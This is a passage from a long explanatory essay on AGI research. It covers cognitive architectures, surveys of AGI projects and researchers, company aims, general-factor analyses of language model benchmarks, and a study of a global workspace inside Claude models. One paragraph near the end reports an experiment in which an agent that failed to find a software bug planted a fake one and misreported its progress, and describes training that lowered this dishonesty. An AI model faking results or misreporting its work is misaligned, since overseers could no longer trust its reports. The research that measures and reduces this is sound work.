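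Teaching can replace some of the programming. Rosie, another Soar agent, learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a human instructor, including their goals, legal moves and special vocabulary. It often generalised from a single lesson, but it still needed close guidance and could not form new abstract concepts by itself. Laird considers this the most serious gap in Soar, which cannot "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some innate knowledge into a capable agent across many tasks.

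He rated his own system, Soar, on fifteen capabilities that he considers important for a humanlike agent. He gave it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no", the last two for a sense of self and common sense. He wrote that many of the items would earn only "partial" on a harsher reading, because showing that an ability exists on a few tasks does not show that it is broad enough for every task.

More computing power did not solve this problem. Some Soar agents have held tens of millions of rules, facts or episodes and still responded in real time, so they could hold much more knowledge than researchers could supply in a useful form. A faster computer lets Soar look further ahead, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge, such as what a kitchen is for. More data helps only if something converts it into suitable rules and facts. Training does the equivalent automatically for a neural network,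 so developers could use more data and faster chips to build more capable networks.

Some architectures learned as neural networks do, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that many of these didn't address reasoning at all. These architectures were used mostly to recognise patterns, from odours to the way people press the keys of a phone. Architectures were meant to bring separate abilities together, but the symbolic ones were still better at reasoning and the neural ones better at perception. Most newer designs were therefore hybrids of the two.

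The lack of shared tests made it hard to tell which designs were better. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, was the only psychological task that researchers had tried on several architectures, and they compared the results with different sets of human data. Only a third of the projects offered their code to others. The average project was about 15 years old, which made design decisions hard to abandon.

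Soar's developers are still trying to compete with learned systems. By 2022, seven years after DeepMind's result, they had begun work on a single agent for Atari games. They expected it to learn orders of magnitude faster than a neural network by using general knowledge about two-dimensional games, but Laird described the project as in its infancy.

### What architectures explain about people

Defenders can reply that this comparison uses the wrong standard, at least for ACT-R. A benchmark score does not explain why a person needs half a second to find an answer, or why two tasks interfere with each other. ACT-R makes numerical predictions about both.

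In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues discuss, people heard a low, middle or high tone and named it aloud. In a separate task, they saw a mark on the left, in the middle or on the right and pressed a matching key. After practice they took 445 milliseconds for the tones and 279 for the marks, and only slightly longer, 456 and 283, when they did both at once. The ACT-R model can explain this even though it allows only one production to fire at a time. Detecting a tone takes longer than detecting the position of a mark, so the two tasks need a production at different moments and rarely have to wait. The model also implies that even the worst timing should slow well-practised people by no more than 50 milliseconds. A later analysis by other researchers found that the worst-case delay was probably between 20 and 40 milliseconds.

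Another experiment tested memory by having people practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some of the people and places appeared in only one sentence and others in three. Participants responded more slowly when a person or place appeared in more sentences, and faster with practice. ACT-R's activation equations predicted the pattern of response times with a correlation of 0.986. The modellers fitted two values to the data, the time people need to read and respond and the scale of retrieval times, but neither affects the correlation.

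These are real achievements that a high score on a mathematics test would not replace, but they have limits as explanations. The retrieval threshold has varied substantially between models, which gives modellers some freedom to fit results after the fact. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's critique, says that no single text fully defines the theory and that parts such as the decay rate change between sources without explanation. Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that replications often rely on a few data points and on guesses about what the participants already knew.

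The reply shows that architectures are useful to psychologists. It is less relevant to whether they are a good route to AGI, because a system can closely match people in a memory experiment and still be unable to do most of what people do. The narrow record is a more direct criticism of Soar, whose main purpose is to support general agents.

### Learned networks inside an architecture

If hand-written knowledge was the main obstacle, an obvious remedy is to keep the architecture and let neural networks supply the knowledge. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules:

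- Perception estimates the present state of the world.
- A world model predicts what would follow from possible actions.
- A cost module rates how undesirable each predicted state is.
- Short-term memory keeps track of past, present and predicted states.
- An actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- A configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

To plan, the actor in LeCun's design proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. The actor then revises the actions, and the process repeats. LeCun also wanted the system to train a fast, reactive network on the results of this slow planning, so that familiar tasks would no longer require planning. Chunking does much the same for Soar. But LeCun's system would learn its world model, largely by observation, whereas a Soar programmer usually writes the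 rules for simulating a move.

He proposed that the world model should predict an abstract description of what comes next and ignore unpredictable details, such as the motion of every leaf on a tree. Meta tested this part of the plan in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model could control arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data by comparing the predicted effects of different movements with a picture of the goal. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts.

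That is good evidence that a machine can learn a usable world model mostly from video, but much weaker evidence for the complete design. For the longer tasks, people divided the job into subgoals by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps. In LeCun's plan, the configurator, which coordinates the other parts, would choose the subgoals. He left open how it would learn to do this, which makes it the least developed part of his architecture.

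Language models offered a quicker way to fill an architecture with knowledge. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton University proposed CoALA, a framework that borrows from Soar. A CoALA agent has a working memory and up to three long-term memories, for experiences, facts and skills. It can act on the outside world, or act internally by reasoning, retrieving a memory or storing a new one. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The language model takes the place of many of the hand-written rules used in Soar.

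CoALA is a way to describe and plan agents, so it has no test score of its own, but some of the agents it describes do. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the building game *Minecraft*, uses the language model GPT-4 to write small programs for tasks such as making a pickaxe. It saves working programs in a library and combines them later. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents of its kind. When the researchers removed the library but kept the same language model, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages. The long-term store of skills therefore added something that the model did not provide alone. However, this evidence comes from one game, and Voyager received the state of the game as text rather than having to see it.

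*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, traces individual mechanisms of ACT-R and Soar into newer agents. It highlights a Soar mechanism that is hard to copy. Soar classifies a tie, a conflict or a missing choice as a different type of impasse, and the type determines what it must work out next. A language model will usually produce a plausible next step whether or not it has enough information to choose one, so designers who want an agent to stop and think at the right moment have to add a way to detect that moment.

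Two recent projects keep Soar and use language models to supply what it lacks. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses the models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language, which directly addresses the effort of programming. Its worked example is the water-jug puzzle, in which the solver measures out a quantity of water using jugs of other sizes. The best solution takes only five decision cycles, so the example is much smaller than TacAir-Soar, where thousands of rules have to work together.

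*CogRec* (2025), a system for recommending products, consults a language model only when Soar reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so the system need not consult the model again in the same situation. This would give a language model a lasting, readable record of what it has worked out, which it normally lacks. However, chunking makes a rule faithful to the reasoning behind it but does not check whether outside advice was true, so if the model gives a bad answer, Soar will store it and reuse it.

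## What do AI researchers and companies aim at today?

In 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, listed 72 projects that it considered to be working towards AGI, including Soar, ACT-R, OpenAI and DeepMind. These projects are a very small part of AI research, but OpenAI and DeepMind train some of the world's most expensive AI models. Whether AI research mostly has narrow aims therefore depends on whether one counts papers, people or computing power.

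### Counting the projects

GCRI has tried twice to list every active AGI project in the world. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Seth Baum (2017) searched the web and went through eight years of the AGI community's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, eleven technical surveys and two online lists. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) added suggestions from readers and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

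Most of the increase came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 25 projects that were active in 2017 but missing from the first list, which raises that year's total to 70.

| | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
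| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A few projects belong to two types of institution, so each column adds up to slightly more than its total.

The recount shows that private companies already had more AGI projects than academia in 2017. Baum's original count had made AGI look largely academic, but it missed many small firms. Academic projects then fell from 21 to 15 in three years, mainly because their leaders moved to other work or retired. Fifteen academic projects worldwide is a small number, which supports the complaint that academics in particular seldom aim at a whole mind.

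Both totals are lower bounds because GCRI relied on public information and searched mostly in English. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that about as many still had none in 2020.

Fitzgerald and colleagues' treatment of deep learning probably matters more. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the method behind language models. They left out projects that used only deep learning and related techniques, unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They explained that there were too many to examine one by one and that including them all would have swamped the results. Under this rule, if two teams each trained one network on text, code and images, and only one said on its website that it was trying to build AGI, only that team would count.

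This rule was a sensible way to keep the survey manageable in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. But large networks trained on broad data have since become the leading candidates for AGI, so a new count under the same rule would depend heavily on how companies describe themselves.

The totals can also exaggerate how much work is going on. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, and a hobbyist's code on GitHub counted as much as DeepMind. GCRI treats a full computer simulation of a brain as a type of AGI, but two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic projects that mostly did neuroscience. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and that other researchers might draw it elsewhere. They also listed separately many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but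 showed little other sign of working on it, so a declared aim is weak evidence of what a group does.

### What researchers put first

Surveys of researchers are another way to test the proposition about aims. AAAI (2025), the association that Brachman once led, surveyed 475 people for its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of these, 67% gave a university or other academic institution as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote two of the results on AGI:

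- 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% put AGI first.
- 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The two percentages in the first result add up to 100, so respondents apparently had to choose one priority over the other, and choosing safety did not necessarily mean rejecting AGI as a goal. A researcher can put safety first and still work on AGI every day, and the leaders of several AI companies would probably say that they do. Some of the 23% who put AGI first may work on something else, such as medical images.

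Respondents looked less divided when AAAI asked about the two goals separately. Among those who answered its questions on reasoning, 89% thought it valuable or essential for research to focus on human-level reasoning, and 92% thought the same of reasoning in particular domains, so most must have valued both. Also, 77% rated the importance of integrating learning with reasoning at 6 or 7 out of 7. These answers suggest that researchers care about more than isolated tasks, but they do not show that researchers want to build a whole mind, because reasoning is only one faculty.

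The percentages may also represent fewer than the full 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, while only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. The figures on AGI may likewise come from a subset of respondents who were particularly interested in it.

The 76% result concerns a method, so someone who doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI may still want to reach it in another way, as the designers of cognitive architectures do. The respondents answered before the report came out in March 2025, so the approaches they had in mind are now somewhat dated. AAAI also asked about halting AGI research until developers can fully control such systems. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, the majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

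O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

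Believing that AGI is inevitable is different from trying to build it, but the two attitudes seem to be related. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that only 29% of all respondents favoured this, while about four in ten opposed it.

A majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. If companies largely determine the field's direction, surveying a mostly academic sample shows only part of what the field is trying to do.

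### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that the company will try to build AGI directly. The charter defines AGI broadly, in terms of economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of a very different definition in an agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. A narrow product could meet that definition if it earned enough, and a general system might not if it was expensive to run.

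Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has long described AGI as the goal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In 2025 he began to speak of "personal superintelligence", meaning a highly capable system that would help each user with their own goals.

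Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That description does not mention AGI. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the term imprecise and said he preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI, so a survey based only on the term "AGI" could miss one of the largest efforts to build a general system.

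All four companies therefore declare broad aims, but a grand mission attracts investors and recruits whatever their staff are working on. Companies also do a lot of specialised work, including DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2020. Companies often said their projects were meant to benefit humanity and rarely mentioned profit, though many were clearly planning to sell something.

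The companies' spending is better evidence of their aims. They have paid for ever larger training runs to produce models that handle many kinds of task, and a company that wanted only a translator or a chess program would have little reason to do this. This spending shows that their most expensive research aims at breadth. It does not prove that they want a cohesive mind, because a broad model is also convenient to sell to many different customers.

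### Papers, people and computing power

Research papers moderately support the claim that AI research is narrow. About half of the language-model papers reviewed in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* had narrow aims. The share is probably higher across the whole field, because the review did not cover most other AI research, where a paper is often about one task, such as detecting tumours or forecasting electricity demand.

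Counting people supports it more strongly. To find survey participants, O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers from January 2020 to February 2024, with 165,226 different authors. GCRI's largest size category in 2020 began at about 50 full-time staff. If all 72 projects had employed 50 people each, the total would have been 3,600, or about 2% of the number of authors. Most projects were much smaller, though a few, including DeepMind, were much larger.

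This comparison is rough. Many of the authors worked in other sciences and only used AI as a tool, and OpenAI and its rivals have hired heavily since 2020. GCRI's rule about deep learning also lowers its count of AGI projects. Still, the true share would have to be more than twenty times the 2% estimate for people working on AGI to be a majority.

Measured by computing power, the answer is nearly the opposite. AAAI says that scale and cost keep academics from developing the leading models, and that more and more AI researchers work for companies, where hardware is easier to get. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry, up from 60% in 2023, although universities still produced the most highly cited research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers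 that it knew of, up from about 40% in 2019.

These figures cover all of industry, and companies use much of their computing power to answer customers' requests, recommend videos and choose advertisements rather than to develop AGI. But training a leading general model takes an enormous number of chips, whereas a university group can often study a single task with a few. A small minority of researchers can therefore use a large share of the computing power in AI research.

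The claim about aims is thus true of most researchers and probably of most papers, but it poorly describes the work that uses the most computing power. It described the whole field better when ten good academics could build a system comparable to the best in industry.

### Should AGI guide the field?

Voss and Jovanović complain that almost nobody in AI works on general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain of nearly the opposite, that AGI has too much influence as the field's "north-star goal". Both complaints can be fair if the first is about the number of researchers and the second is about money, computing power and public attention.

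Blili-Hamelin and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They argue that talk of AGI worsens six problems, which they call traps:

- Illusion of consensus: people use one term for different goals and so fail to discuss their disagreements.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes claims hard to refute. In one case, researchers took a model's ability to connect objects with their visual setting as evidence of "imagination".
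- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat the choice of which abilities count as purely technical, although it also depends on social and ethical priorities.
- Goal lottery: luck and incentives determine which goals researchers adopt. A company may prefer a definition based on economic value because it suits its business.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
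- Normalized exclusion: experts in other disciplines, people whom the technology affects, and researchers without huge computers have little say in the goals.

Generality debt is perhaps the most useful of these ideas. The name comes from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. A hospital can test a program for reading chest X-rays against the diagnoses of experienced radiologists, because the program's purpose is clear. It's much harder to define normal conditions of use for a system that its developer advertises as able to do anything.

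The word "general" also has several meanings. It can mean that a system performs many tasks it was trained for, can learn any new task, or accepts many kinds of input. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings and want researchers to say which one they are pursuing and why it is desirable.

They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and methods, and a larger role for other disciplines and affected communities. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different kinds of AI research instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

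The paper gives many examples of the six problems but less evidence that aiming at AGI makes them worse. Showing this would require comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that does not. Narrow goals can clearly lead to the same problems. The paper gives the pursuit of higher benchmark scores as an example of the goal lottery, but Ott complained of the same habit in narrow subfields. Another of its examples is the long neglect of neural networks, most of which happened before the term "AGI" was in common use.

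Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. For example, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind describes levels of AGI that resemble the official levels of automation for cars, and separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. The ten-part definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, published a few months after Blili-Hamelin's paper, is a similar attempt to be specific. A laboratory that adopted it could see which abilities its models lack and work on those. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps they describe.

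They still reject the reply, for three reasons. First, people often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having a variety of goals. Second, they think that however carefully people define "intelligence" and "general", the words encourage exaggerated hopes and fears. Third, they say that if the field needs a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

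The second reason is a good argument against the term but a weaker one against the aim, since Anthropic has largely dropped the term and still wants to build a very general system. The third reason does not settle much either, because "benefiting human beings" is no more specific than AGI, and OpenAI already promises in its charter to benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. This is true for particular groups, such as patients or students, but then the specific goals for each group guide the research, and the overall goal adds little.

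Another reply follows from Brachman's concern that a field made only of specialities neglects how the parts of intelligence work together. A common goal could correct this, but the whole field need not adopt it. Some researchers could work on integrating these parts while others worked on diagnosing disease or saving energy.

The case for variety can even support more AGI research, provided it uses different methods. Companies have put most of their computing power into one family of methods, and 76% of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. GCRI found only 15 academic AGI projects in 2020, and some of their leaders were approaching retirement. A public funder who accepted this argument might therefore spend more on AGI research at universities, especially on approaches that companies have little interest in trying.

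## Does training one network on broad data produce one general ability?

The methods that use most of the companies' computing power begin with a narrow task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. It gives every token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. This is 0.69 if the model gave that token 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

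The task is narrow, but the texts cover many subjects. Adding helps to predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, and keeping track of who was in which room helps to predict the name a fictional detective will announce. One network has to make all these predictions, and it is too small to memorise every text. A procedure for adding lowers the penalty for wrong predictions on invoices, physics problems and expense claims, so training tends to strengthen it more than a memorised total that fits one document.

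*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) mentions a network that another researcher trained only on written records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Nothing in its training data described the board, but the network developed an internal map of the 8×8 board and an estimate of the opponent's skill. Both made the next move easier to predict.

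Training a network to predict text rewards an ability only as far as it improves predictions, and it rewards reproducing common mistakes. Because the network learns from separate documents, training does not reward remembering what a user explained the day before.

After training a model to predict text, developers extend its abilities through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, software checks the answers or runs the programs, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model can improve beyond the texts it learned from because the reward depends on correctness rather than resemblance to existing text. But this method works most directly in mathematics and programming, so its contribution to general ability depends on how far the gains spread to other subjects.

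### How far gains in mathematics spread

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that developers had trained further to reason, to see whether their gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks. These tasks included science questions, coding and planning, as well as conversation and following instructions, which need less reasoning. The paper's Transferability Index is positive if a model's gain carries over and negative if the model gets worse at the other tasks. For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gain did not carry over.

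The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies that imitated worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities, while those trained with reinforcement learning improved in other domains too. Imitation changed the network's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why it damaged other abilities.

Because this comparison was controlled, it is better evidence about the cause than the survey of finished models, but it used only one fairly small model. If the result holds more widely, the training method as well as the subject affects whether a gain spreads to other abilities. A high score in mathematics would then be weak evidence of general improvement without knowing how the model achieved it.

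### Looking for a general factor

If many abilities have something in common, models that do well on one test should also do well on others. Psychologists have observed this pattern in people since 1904, and they call the statistical dimension behind it the general factor, or g. They find it with factor analysis. These made-up scores for four models show how the method works:

| Model | Released | History | Algebra | Coding |
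|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 80 | 78 |

The analysis starts with the correlation between each pair of tests, which runs from −1 to 1. Here all three correlations are above 0.9. The next step is to find the weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between the models. In this table it is almost a plain average, and it accounts for 97% of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. (Strictly, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis is a close relative that first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test.)

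*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models, taken from a public website after removing near-duplicates. The twelve tests were meant to cover four broad abilities from the CHC theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

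Models may differ from people here partly because of how they were tested. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are unusually reliable, and on the six shortest tests the average correlation was only 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and similar tests tend to produce similar scores. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid calling their factor AGI. They also leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill and knowledge absorbed from training.

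*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It concludes that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. The number of factors also depends on the sample. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

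Epoch AI goes further and reduces a model's results on dozens of benchmarks to one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model should score 88% if a(C − D) is 2, and 12% if it is −2. Researchers can use the formula to compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, provided other models' scores link the two sets.

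Epoch's index would be of little use if a model's scores in one area did not help predict its scores in others. But its formula assumes a single dimension, so the index does not prove that there is only one. When Epoch looked for a second dimension, it found one that separated models good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch called this dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored so high on it.

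### Why scores can rise together

The made-up table also illustrates the main objection to reading a general factor as a general ability. In each year, the model that is better at history is worse at algebra and coding. History has a strong positive correlation with the other two tests only because scores differ between the two pairs of models, which are two years apart. Subtracting each year's average lowers both correlations to −1. Similarly, a psychologist who tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together would find a very large general factor that mostly reflected age.

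Size could have the same effect as date, because companies that can afford a larger network usually also use more data and better methods. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability correlated at 0.54 with a network's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. That is about 29% of the variance, so size explains part of the general factor but probably not most of it. Ability rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

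Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested the objection about dates. Only 19 of his 39 models had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and kept only each model's distance above or below that line. All the correlations stayed positive, and one component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

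The real models passed this test, which the models in the made-up table would have failed. So a model that is good for its date in one area tends to be good for its date in others. The result is provisional because there were so few models and because Krakauer did not control for model size or the companies' skill.

He also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group contained only four models, and the best models were approaching full marks on some of the older tests. When every model gets nearly everything right, the remaining differences can be mostly noise.

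Krakauer also sees signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing the factor would make the average roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like, because the factor is almost an average of the five tests, and a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. But competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. These pairings are more informative and suggest two partly separate groups of skills, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

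Even if a general factor remained after every correction, it would describe differences between models, not how abilities are connected inside one model. Expensive phones tend to have better cameras, screens and processors than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of phones would find a strong general factor, even though the camera doesn't use the screen to take pictures. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related argument about people in 1916, when he proposed that test scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes.

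Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks, because it relies on differences between models. If no model could store a new long-term memory, they would all score zero on a test of that ability, and the general factor would be as strong as before. The factor is therefore decent evidence that progress in language models has been broad, but whether their abilities form one system depends on what happens inside a single network.

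### A shared workspace inside a language model

Global workspace theory describes how the brain shares information. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons. In this theory, specialised processes, such as those for vision and movement, work in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment, a little of their information enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain's adjustments to a reader's posture and breathing, which the reader doesn't notice, with a plan to go shopping, which the reader can describe and reason about.

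The designers of IDA, the program that found postings for Navy sailors, built such a workspace into it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigated whether something similar had developed on its own in Anthropic's Claude models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token it has read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of these activations that correspond to concepts the model could put into words. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which measures how a tiny change in an activation would affect the activations in the final layer, from which the model calculates its next token. For layer ℓ, the lens is

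J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 pieces of text. From it, the researchers calculated one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. If they pushed an activation along the "spider" direction, the model generally became more likely to say "spider", either at once or later. The average makes it possible to pick out concepts that the model could mention in many situations, and not just the word it is about to produce in one of them.

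Usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the combinations that such small sets can form. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a large effect on what the model did.

In one experiment, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Using the lens, the researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

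Swapping the animal worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the number directly. This suggests that the model represented the animal first and then used it to work out the number of legs, and that the spider direction doesn't simply contain a trace of the number 8.

Another experiment tested whether different abilities use the same representation. The researchers gave the model sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and swapped France for China in the same way each time. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

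The successes show that several abilities can use one shared representation, a kind of integration that a phone with ten unrelated apps lacks. The failures are harder to interpret. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens, which can only find concepts expressible as a single token, may have missed the right representation.

### What bypasses the workspace

Much of the model's processing did not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

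The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position and tested the model on fourteen tasks. It could still judge whether a review was positive, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at analogies, translation, summarizing and questions that needed several steps, and on tasks like these it fell well below Haiku 4.5. Its math scores fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

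A training experiment is further evidence that what a model can say affects what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions, asking it to report on its progress in situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed J-space directions for words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Training on one activity therefore improved another, largely through concepts that both used.

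The J-space also resembles the theory's workspace in structure. It carries meaningful content mainly in the middle layers, and later parts of the network amplify its directions much more strongly than most others. Its capacity is small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at any point. It could hold far more words from a single category, but probably because it was representing the category.

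Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a model that had only learned to predict text, so a J-space can form without the later training. They do not claim to have found every part of the workspace that the theory describes. A language model has no obvious set of isolated processors, and information passes through its layers once for each token, whereas signals in the brain circulate in loops. The lens also lists concepts without their relations, so it can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" but can't show how the model connects them.

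Anthropic was studying its own models, which makes outside checks valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, reproduced the main results on a different company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he is not convinced of every detail that Gurnee and colleagues report, and he takes no firm position on whether this memory is a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, while researchers at Eleos AI Research, who study possible consciousness in AI, are uncertain about parts of the argument for a workspace. Anthropic invited all of them to write their responses.

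Whatever we call it, the J-space is evidence from inside the network that a language model integrates its abilities within a single task. It does not give such models the continuity they lack.

### Fractured and entangled knowledge

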